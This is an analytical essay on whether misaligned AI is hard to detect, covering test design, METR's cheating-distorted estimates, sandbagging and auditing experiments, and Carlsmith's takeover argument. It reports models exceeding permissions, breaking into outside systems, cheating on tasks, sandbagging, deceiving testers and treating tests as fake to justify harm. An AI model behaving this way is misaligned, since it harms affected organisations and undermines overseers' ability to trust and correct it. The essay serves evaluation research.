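Bun's size made the translation hard to produce but not equally hard to test, because the developers had spent about five years building a standard to test it against. The 11 days do not include that work. The tests were also not written in Zig, so nobody had to translate them and risk misreading the code and the tests in the same way.

Bun's developers also use a standard that they did not write. Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026) report in *Bun 1.4* that on every change they run the tests for Node.js, the older program that Bun is meant to replace. Bun passes 349 of 358 tests for handling files, but only 22 of 110 for the module that helps programmers inspect running code. A test suite written by Bun's own team might have left out what the team had not yet built. In October the team added a type checker, translated from an existing one, which looks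 for mismatched kinds of data in TypeScript programs. Sumner (2026) announced in *Bun v1.4.3* that it passes all of TypeScript's own conformance tests.

In these cases, mistakes are easy to detect in any behaviour that the existing standard covers, however likely the builders were to make them. The same is true of an optimising compiler that testers can compare with a plain one. The standard is useful because it existed before the new system or came from other people, and because a computer can apply it to thousands of cases.

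MCAS was a small addition to a familiar aircraft, but no earlier version had performed its function, and its designers also decided what counted as a safe response. New systems often have to be tested this way, with testers working out what the system should do from the same incomplete knowledge as its builders. A misunderstanding that causes a fault is therefore also likely to hide it. This is a reason to expect systems that are hard to build because they are new to be hard to test as well, and to expect this much less of systems that are hard to build because they are large.

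## Testing trained AI models

Like the designers of MCAS, the developers of a large language model have no earlier system that does everything the new one should do, and they judge it partly by expectations that nobody has written down. They train the model to predict text, then have it attempt many tasks, score the attempts, and adjust its internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. They do not write the program that produces its answers, so no programmer can point to the line that contains a fault. A fault is usually a tendency, such as agreeing with users who are wrong.

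### What training changes

Developers can precisely specify only some of the behaviour they want. OpenAI, for example, wants its agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser) to stay within the limits a user sets but keep working when they meet an obstacle. In Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, says this balance is difficult to find. Without a rule that settles every case, developers have to reward something that only approximates what they want, which raises construction difficulty. Testers also need such a rule to judge borderline actions, so its absence lowers detectability.

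A trained model also has no parts that testers can check one at a time. Bun's developers could test the code that reads files separately from the code that inspects running programs, but a model has no separate component for honesty. Testers can instead break a long task into steps and test each one, but the model may then seem more cautious than it is during the whole task. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Researchers later took the outputs that one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had received during its incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident,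 the model had clearly identified such signs as real in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions.

Tests of one agent may also fail to predict how a team of agents behaves. Researchers publishing with Anthropic found that teams produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. The lack of separate parts mainly makes failures harder to detect, but it also makes them harder to repair, because training changes the whole model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that reducing one failure can make another worse.

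Finally, training rewards a model for passing tests, and developers may then check the model with the same kind of test. The model will pass whether training has removed a bad tendency or only stopped it from showing in tests of that kind. When Chen and colleagues' system trained models to do well on a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Reusing the same kind of test therefore lowers detectability. Training on tests can also raise construction difficulty, because a badly designed test rewards the wrong behaviour. Anthropic reports that models which learn *reward hacking*, i.e. earning high scores in ways their developers did not intend, can go on to cross other boundaries.

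For trained models, the missing specification and the reward for passing tests each raise both d, the chance that builders make a fault, and m, the chance that tests miss it. This is a reason to expect coupling, but it does not show how strong the coupling is.

### Three estimates for one model

Testers usually want to know what a model can do before they look for faults, and this has become harder to measure. In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

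METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows to get a better score. METR's estimate depends almost entirely on how it counts those attempts.

| How METR counts attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
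|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaving them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

If a model cheats on a task, that attempt does not show whether it could have finished the task honestly. Counting all such attempts as failures assumes that it never could, and counting them all as successes assumes that it always could. Apart from sampling error, the figure for honest performance should therefore lie between the two results, but these differ by a factor of at least 24. Excluding the attempts removes the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

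METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but based this on benchmark scores OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

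The wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so capability may not be the only reason for the high rate. But a model that can find more ways to reach a high score will exploit a test's weaknesses more, so flaws like those in SWE-bench Pro are a bigger problem when testing such a model.

METR also found the cheating, and other misbehaviour that OpenAI had told it about, partly reassuring. The misbehaviour was fairly open and OpenAI had detected it, which suggested to METR that the company would also detect worse tendencies. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A drop in the count could mean that d has fallen or that m has risen, and METR thinks ordinary tests before release cannot distinguish the two.

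METR was confident partly because OpenAI does not train its models to make their written reasoning look better. The reasoning is therefore a more independent check than the models' answers.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported in September 2025 that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run. Testers usually look for it in a model's written reasoning, which can leave out things that affect the model's behaviour, so such rates may be too low.

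A model that recognises a cyberattack as simulated may behave worse than it would in a real one, so a test may reveal too many faults rather than too few, which is the usual worry. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed an unauthorised simulated attack on the software supply chain (an attack through the software that a target relies on) in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards. It accepted that recognising the simulation could have influenced some of the behaviour, but still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions.

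After its incidents, Anthropic built a similar test around a security exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In all the harmful runs, the model's reasoning described the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the rest it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors.

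The environment was a simulation, so this reasoning was correct, but similar reasoning had been wrong in the real incident. The test results could be from a model that would stop if it met real people, or from one that tends to conclude it is in a simulation whenever it needs to break a rule. Anthropic is unsure how realistic the test is, and points out that the AI system running it was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

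A further experiment suggests that a model's statements about its situation are a poor guide to its actions. Anthropic's researchers returned to the point in the record where Mythos 5 was about to commit to a harmful plan and strengthened the evidence that the target was real. The share of continuations in which the model's reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%. When the researchers added a line stating that the target was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of cases it looked for a simulated alternative.

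More realistic tests would help, but they are harder to run safely. Anthropic's incidents happened because models that should have been in a closed exercise could reach real systems. But if testers cut a model off completely, the test looks more artificial, and the model's behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would act in the world.

### Faults planted on purpose

Leike proposed inserting flaws into a model's answers. Other researchers have instead trained a model to have an unwanted tendency, given it to testers who did not know what the tendency was, and counted how often the testers found it.

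Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden objective related to reward hacking, then gave it to four teams. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. *Sandbagging* means concealing an ability, for example by failing a test of dangerous skills on purpose. One team trained five models, two of which performed below their ability on certain tests unless the question contained a password. The password let the researchers prove that the ability was still there. The other three models were harmless but had odd habits that might look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives.

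A second team had 160 working hours to identify which of five models were sandbagging. It could read their answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. It classified one model correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it got two right, one fewer than if it had called every model harmless.

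Training was still the most useful kind of access. Training on a single correct example of how to answer a test question restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. Training worked less well for detection because it sometimes improved the harmless models too. Developers could therefore remove this kind of fault without knowing whether a model had it, which programmers can rarely do with ordinary code. But underperformance that depends on a password may be easier to remove than sandbagging that arises in other ways. Results from one team and a handful of models also cannot give a reliable detection rate.

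Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human testers with an AI agent so that they could repeat this kind of experiment many times. They trained each copy of a language model to have one of 14 tendencies, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions. They planted each tendency with either conversations that showed it or documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each copy not to admit to the tendency, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

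| What the agent could do besides chatting with the model | Runs in which it found the tendency |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue a piece of plain text | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Supply the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Alter the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

For the second, third and fourth rows, another AI model prepared a varied set of prompts. When the agent had to come up with its own prompts, these three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Altering the model's internal activity made the agent's results worse because the altered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the agent followed these leads.

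How the researchers trained the models mattered as much as which tools the agent used. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned the tendency from documents and received the milder training against admitting it. It succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on models that learned the tendency from conversations and received the stronger training, which explicitly penalised admissions. On these models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Training a model not to admit its tendency when asked directly therefore also made other kinds of test less effective.

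The agent was better at checking guesses than at making them. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only gave the answers needed to pass the tests. A tool showed the agent that the model's internal activity was related to programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never tried the kind of task that would have revealed the cheating.

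A tool that is no better on average may still be worth adding if it misses different things. Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model tests another in long invented scenarios, made the agent slightly worse overall. But the agent found the tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's results, compared with 17 of 64 with ordinary chat. It found excessive concern about animal welfare in 37 runs with Petri's results and 60 with ordinary chat. If runs are independent for any one tendency, two runs with ordinary chat would both miss a given tendency about 27% of the time, averaged over these two tendencies. The figure is about 15% for two runs with Petri's results and about 14.5% for one run of each. This is a smaller example of the effect Littlewood and colleagues found among people who checked and tested railway software.

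Like the railway study, all these experiments can estimate m but not d, because the researchers chose the faults. A tendency that comes from short, narrow training may also be easier to find than one that develops gradually throughout training.

### Looking inside the model

*Interpretability* researchers try to relate a trained model's internal activity to concepts that people understand. This might reveal a tendency that the model never shows in tests.

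The evidence so far is mixed. In AuditBench, one model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only in discussions of specific laws. An agent that could only chat with the model found this in one of 16 runs. A *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label, raised this to eight, and a tool that describes the activity in words raised it to 14. But two of the prompting techniques, which don't examine internal activity, raised it to 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that examine internal activity helped here, but having the model write the user's next message revealed the behaviour in almost every run.

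Taylor and colleagues had more success with *probes*, simple detectors that they trained to recognise signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes detected deception in one sandbagging model across many tests, and worked much better than methods that used only the model's answers. But they also raised false alarms about harmless models with odd habits, and the team found the results hard to trust.

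Anthropic used interpretability to investigate another of its incidents, involving an internal research model. Researchers asked the model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 responses it indicated that it would not, but in 210 of these it carried on with the task anyway. Using a tool that translates internal activity into text, the researchers found a consistent sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and no reliable sign in the responses where the model acknowledged that the target was real and stopped. The model's answers alone could not supply this kind of evidence, but the sign was rare and the tool sometimes invents explanations. The researchers still put more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because they have more experience interpreting them.

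### Failures that already have a test

Chen and colleagues' study, published in August 2026, is the best evidence that known faults in trained models are becoming easier to repair. It covers ten alignment failures, including deception, privacy violations and *sycophancy* (giving in to a user's opinion instead of sticking to the truth). For each failure, the researchers chose three to five benchmarks and had five AI agents work for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, used it to train a small language model for about half an hour, and received a score. To calculate the score, the researchers measured what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one the method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40%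 but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent could not do well by neglecting one of the tests.

The agents reduced all ten failures. For each one, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The best methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and did better in almost all comparisons that used Petri. The researchers had collected 30 ideas for seven of the failures from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. However, the people who contributed ideas could not revise them after seeing the results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. In March, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had reported in *A3* that an automated system reduced several similar failures,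 including sycophancy and political bias.

Chen and colleagues chose these ten failures partly because tests could already measure them. They also used a model for a given failure only if its scores left room for improvement and the tests had enough examples to distinguish a real gain from noise, so they studied faults with a low m. Their results show that construction difficulty falls quickly when faults are easy to detect. They don't show how often training produces faults that no benchmark covers, and Chen and colleagues point out that without a benchmark the agents have nothing to optimise.

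The repairs may also have made the models worse at following instructions. On a test of this skill, the repaired models scored lower for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. The test had so few questions that the researchers could only be sure of drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so none of these drops disqualified a method.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best solution, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on an alignment audit with Petri, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had used Petri's scores to choose between solutions, so Petri was no longer an independent test of the result.

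### What testers found before release, and what they missed

Anthropic's incidents are an example of a failure with no benchmark. The company had audited its models before release since at least 2025, when it tested Claude Opus 4 for hidden goals and other faults, but the audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. When it did, Mythos 5 failed in most runs. As with Ariane 5, a test that nobody had thought to run could easily detect the fault.

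Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks where the right response was to accept failure. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the practice was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

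Even the incidents were hard to find afterwards. A search of about 141,000 records of earlier tests found three, but missed some records in which models had internet access. A fourth came to light in August, and a wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as severe.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain said that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which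 the article does not name. Digital Trends adds that it had become better at completing complex tasks. The tests therefore caught faults that had become worse in a more capable model. The testers could check whether it was worse than the previous model without deciding exactly how much deception would be acceptable.

In the other case, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that AI developers use. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Eastern Eye reports that the incident involved more than 1,000 agents.

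The testers who examined GPT-6.1 Astra measured honesty and obedience to limits, while the July test measured hacking skill. The agents' most serious failure in July took place outside the test environment, on another company's systems, so the victim could see it before the developer could. The July failure may have made GPT-6.1 Astra's failure easier to catch, because OpenAI had spent months investigating agents that went beyond their limits by the time it decided not to release the model. Outsiders cannot tell what the same tests missed.

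In late September, OpenAI temporarily stopped using its most capable models with external tools after another agent got through a gap in its network restrictions. The pause covers evaluation as well as training, so until it ends, the company cannot run the tests most likely to show how those models behave when they can act on the outside world.

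## Whether hard-to-align AI would also be hard to recognise as misaligned

OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back because tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor. Some people fear that tests will give no such warning about much more capable systems. They expect these systems to be hard to align, and a misaligned one to do well enough in tests that somebody deploys it. The risk depends on how likely each of these is and on whether they tend to happen together.

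### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides its argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. They concern *advanced agents*, the table's term for AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would help them. Carlsmith counts an advanced agent as misaligned if faulty objectives would lead it to seek power in ways that nobody intended. Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

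| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced agents | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would stay aligned in use than misaligned ones that are "superficially attractive to deploy" | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of those in use seek power and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
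| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, i.e. it destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called these numbers unstable. When he tried low and high estimates for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

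The premise about alignment would be false if aligned agents were easy to build, but also if misaligned ones were always plainly useless, because then nobody would deploy them. Carlsmith gives the example of house-cleaning robots. If developers could not give them the right objectives, he would expect few profitable robots rather than many that kill people's cats. So the 40% covers both the difficulty of aligning a system and the difficulty of recognising a misaligned one. It does not show how much of the doubt comes from each, or whether the two difficulties would occur together.

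People may also choose to use an AI that they know is misaligned. Carlsmith imagines scientists who create chimpanzees more intelligent than humans and keep them in a laboratory, where they design vaccines and business strategies in return for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees would take power if they got the chance, and people may well know this. But during a pandemic, or when a rival army had started to use the chimpanzees, some people would still give them more influence. Better tests would not help in that case, because detecting misalignment matters only if developers would hold back once they knew about it.

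Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that companies have commercial reasons to avoid a catastrophe, but that if misaligned behaviour is hard to foresee before deployment, well-meaning developers and regulators may lack the tools to prevent it.

Some of Carlsmith's reasons for doubting the alignment premise concern testing. An agent that pretends to be aligned must care about the future enough to want to be deployed, gain something from deployment, and get past people who are looking for this behaviour. He expects ordinary tests to reveal many problems unless agents deceive successfully.

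Developers reject systems that fail their tests badly, so the misaligned agents in use would mostly be ones that are hard to recognise as misaligned. Accident investigators mostly see faults that got past the tests for the same reason. This would happen whether or not systems that are hard to align are also hard to test, so it is not evidence that they are.

### The objection to multiplying

Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, agreed with Carlsmith that the risk was at least 5%, but argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that it was far higher. He worked from a shorter version of the argument in Carlsmith's appendix.

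| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced agents | 65% | 85% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| Misaligned agents in use disempower people on a catastrophic scale | 20% | 95% |
| All three | 5% | 77% |

Soares suspected that Carlsmith's 5% came mainly from the format. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability of around one half, so three steps multiply to 12.5% and six to 1.6%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's figure lies between the two. Soares called this the *multi-stage fallacy*. He argued that if the first few steps of a forecast come true, some underlying force is probably responsible, and the forecaster should then consider the remaining steps much more likely. His example was a forecast in which the statistician Nate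 Silver had underestimated Donald Trump.

Multiplying the premises is not a mistake in itself. For any two events,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

This holds whether or not A and B have a common cause. Carlsmith made each probability conditional on the earlier premises, and if these conditional probabilities are right, they already allow for every kind of dependence. Thorstad (2026) restates the argument without these conditions in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, but notes the change.

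So the objection has to be that forecasters are bad at estimating such probabilities. Carlsmith also warned of this. Forecasters find it hard to imagine having learned that three surprising things are true, so they may treat a fourth as less connected to them than it is. People also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the overall estimate. But he thought some claims do need many steps. Someone who predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you should multiply the probabilities of the steps. If one cause drives several steps, such as Trump being a very effective campaigner, Carlsmith would make that cause a premise and estimate its probability directly.

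Multiplying the probabilities of several conditions can also make survival look unlikely. Soares gave an example in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), alignment is fairly easy (75%), and researchers take it seriously and work on it competently (60%). These multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that the result depends mostly on whether survival requires all three, since a research community that isn't very competent might still solve an easy problem.

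Little of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% comes from disagreement about detecting misalignment. Changing only the alignment premise in Carlsmith's calculation to Soares's 95% gives 12%, and changing only the last premise gives 22%. Soares expects little chance to correct a mistake after deployment because he thinks an AI system with good enough reasoning could kill everyone quickly, for example with tiny machines it had designed.

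Carlsmith also doubted that one cause drives all the steps. How hard alignment is seems unrelated to how soon advanced AI arrives or how well society responds. He saw a link only in the forecaster's beliefs, because if pessimists turn out to be right about one of these questions, they are more likely to be right about the others. This is plausible for timing, but alignment and detection are linked more directly. Developers who cannot understand how a system works inside will have trouble both giving it the right objectives and noticing that it has the wrong ones.

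### An easy world and a hard world

Suppose a forecaster thinks alignment is equally likely to turn out easy or hard. Let d be the chance that developers produce a misaligned system and m the chance that their tests miss it. The formula is the same as for escaped faults, except that the averages are over the two possible worlds instead of over kinds of fault. In the easy world d is 0.1 and in the hard world it is 0.9, so its average is 0.5. The average of m is also 0.5 in every row below.

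| How alignment and detection go together | Easy world: d × m | Hard world: d × m | Average chance of an unnoticed misaligned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection is equally hard in both worlds | 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 | 25% |
| Detection is harder where alignment is harder | 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.9 × 0.8 | 37% |
| Detection is easier where alignment is harder | 0.1 × 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.2 | 13% |

The covariance is +0.12 in the middle row and −0.12 in the last.

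In the middle row, the system has a 50% chance of being misaligned. If it is misaligned, there is a 90% chance that the world is the hard one, so the chance that tests miss the fault is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. The chance that the system is misaligned and the tests miss it is therefore 50% of 74%, or 37%. A forecaster who multiplies 50% by the average m of 50% gets only 25%, because this leaves out the evidence that misalignment gives about the world, much as a failed program in Eckhardt and Lee's model is evidence that the input was a hard one.

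The error grows with the number of steps. If we also include the chance that people fail to correct the system after deployment, 20% in the easy world and 80% in the hard one, the careful answer is 29% and the careless answer is 12.5%. The careful answer is then 2.3 times the careless one, up from 1.5 times without this step.

But dependence can raise the estimate only so far. Even if catastrophe were certain in the hard world and impossible in the easy one, its probability would be 50%, the chance that the world is hard. An estimate of 77% also requires believing that the hard world is more likely than the easy one, and correcting for the multi-stage fallacy gives no reason to believe that.

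### Repairing only what one can see

The sign of the covariance depends on whether misalignment is harder or easier to detect when alignment is hard. Wentworth's 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives reasons to expect that it is harder. Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth thinks that if this works for alignment, people will probably survive advanced AI, so work to reduce the risk should focus on cases where it does not.

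The essay mentions two familiar cases. Capabilities might jump so suddenly that developers have to get the first dangerous system right on the first attempt, or a system might behave well to deceive its developers. Most of the essay is about more ordinary ways that problems go unnoticed. In one example, a software executive pays developers for every change that reduces the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers remove the messages, and the program fails silently instead.

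In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's behaviour and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. Wentworth argues that this corrects some faults but also favours faults that the raters overlook. In one experiment, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to place itself between the ball and the viewer, so that it only appeared to hold the ball.

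Suppose, for illustration, that such training lowers d, the share of systems with a fault, from 0.5 to 0.1 but raises m, the chance that testers miss a fault, from 0.2 to 0.9. The share of systems in which testers find a fault, d × (1 − m), would fall from 40% to 1%. This could be misleading, because the share with a fault that testers miss would fall only from 10% to 9%.

A system can hide its behaviour from a test without intending to deceive. Carlsmith retells an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from reproducing too fast. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there. Ofria then randomised the test inputs, and the organisms evolved to perform certain tasks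 only some of the time, so enough of them passed the test and reproduced faster afterwards.

People sometimes miss a fault because they do not know what to look for. In Wentworth's invented example, somebody asks an AI system for a cheap fusion generator, builds it and shares the plans. The generator works perfectly, but nobody had asked whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Other faults take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but no laboratory test revealed its effects on people, because such a test would have had to run for decades on a large scale.

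### Replies to Wentworth

One commenter thought Wentworth had set up a false choice between worlds where iteration works and worlds where it fails. The commenter argued that if iteration can work to varying degrees, and survival requires it to work well enough, a method that fixes some problems and hides others could still raise it past that minimum. Wentworth replied that he thought middle cases were rare. Companies already fix the faults that customers complain about, so in his view more research of that kind would matter only if the world fell into a narrow middle range. The commenter pointed out that Wentworth also put the probability of failure close to 1, which amounts to predicting one outcome rather than two. Wentworth agreed that this was his real view. Neither offered evidence about how the difficulty is distributed.

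Another commenter on the essay thought a sudden jump in capability was only an extreme case of a general problem, which is that people may have a limited number of attempts before an irreversible catastrophe. They have none if the jump is sudden and perhaps many if progress is slow, though the problem keeps changing as systems improve.

Even with only one attempt at the dangerous system, researchers can learn something beforehand. They can plant faults in weaker models, as Sheshadri and colleagues did in AuditBench, and find out which methods reveal them. This weakens the claim that alignment cannot be an experimental science. But it is still unclear which of these experiments resemble the dangerous case, and companies don't have to wait for the answer.

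A later post, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, accepts that iteration would probably fail but denies that anyone can know this in advance. It imagines a system called Yunna, which its developers train to be *corrigible*, i.e. willing to let people correct it or shut it down. Thousands of copies work together, each about as able as a very intelligent person. The training examples contain mistakes, so Yunna is only roughly corrigible. But security experts guard it, and researchers read its reasoning, examine its internal activity and set traps for it.

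The post gives a 25% chance that a jump in capability ruins the project, a 50% chance that hidden faults or deception ruin it, and a 70% chance that confusion about what corrigibility means ruins it. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%.

Dependence would raise this figure. If the three dangers had a common cause, they would tend to occur together or not at all, and the chance of avoiding all of them could be as high as 30%. A common cause makes any outcome that requires several things to happen more likely than the product of their separate chances. Here that raises the estimated chance of survival, which requires avoiding every danger. In Carlsmith's argument it raises the estimated chance of catastrophe, because catastrophe is the outcome that requires several things to happen.

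A critic of the post objected that training can reward Yunna for saying she has searched her own mind for bad intentions, but not for actually doing it. The reply compared her to a pupil learning algebra. A teacher cannot see the pupil's understanding directly, but can set harder questions, leave the room and ask for an explanation, and each correct answer is some evidence of understanding. The critic thought that people who rely on such indirect evidence usually turn out to have measured something else. He argued that fields with this problem make progress when enough customers can recognise a bad product, and otherwise mostly stagnate or fake their results.

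The comparison with the pupil is weakest on motives. Correct answers to hard questions show that a pupil can do algebra, whatever the pupil's motives. But a misaligned system that knows what the testers want can behave as well in a test as an aligned one, so good behaviour helps distinguish the two only if the misaligned system would sometimes slip.

### A steam engine that must work the first time

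People also disagree about how bad the easy world could be. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, has compared the case where developers only have to train away easily detected faults to building a steam engine. He expects them to succeed in that case, but accepts that they could fail.

One objection starts from the history of steam power. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and in 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle that lacked brakes and, according to one story, ran into a wall. Pumps stay where they are, so experience with them would not have shown that a vehicle needs brakes. If an engineer in 1765 had to get the first vehicle right or die, the problem would not be very hard, but a missing brake would be fatal before anyone could fix it.

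Developers might align one AI system and then find that their methods fail on the next, for reasons that a few more experiments would have made clear. They may not get the chance to run those experiments if the new system is capable enough to pass the tests that revealed the earlier system's faults. Or they may know what to do but skip it because a competitor is close behind.

Small chances also add up over successive systems. If d and m are both 0.1, the chance that any one system is misaligned and unnoticed is 1%, but the chance of at least one such system in twenty is 18% if the risks are independent. The steam-engine argument is strongest if each new system differs a lot from the last. If developers improve systems in small steps and their methods carry over, most new faults will resemble ones they already know how to find.

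### What carries over from engineering

Developers who misunderstand what they want will build the misunderstanding into both the training and the tests. Different companies may also fail for the same reason. Reviewing Carlsmith's report in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) doubted that many different AI systems would all be misaligned in the same way and deceive people together for years. He expected competing systems, such as American and Chinese military AI, to hold one another in check, and thought there would be many chances for one to give the others away. Carlsmith answered that the systems have an obvious common cause of misalignment. If nobody has worked out how to align advanced agents, everyone who builds one builds a misaligned one, whether or not the agents cooperate.

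But even if companies all fail to align their systems, they may not all fail to notice. If ten companies each have a misaligned agent, and each agent independently has an 80% chance of going unnoticed, the chance that nobody notices any of them is only 11%. If all ten companies use the same tests and assumptions, that chance could be close to 80%. As with Knight and Leveson's students, separate work helps only to the extent that different people find different things difficult.

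The statistics of rare failures apply poorly to misaligned AI, because the rule of three requires tests that resemble real use. The counter in the Therac-25 returned to zero on every 256th pass whether or not an engineer was watching, but an agent that can tell a test from real use might pass a million tests and then fail soon after deployment. Carlsmith notes that planes and nuclear plants can be dangerous but never try to look safer than they are, and he considers computer security a closer comparison.

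More realistic tests do not completely solve this. An agent in use has more influence on the world than one in a test, and a misaligned agent may respond to that difference. Testers cannot remove the difference without giving the agent that influence before they have decided whether to grant it.

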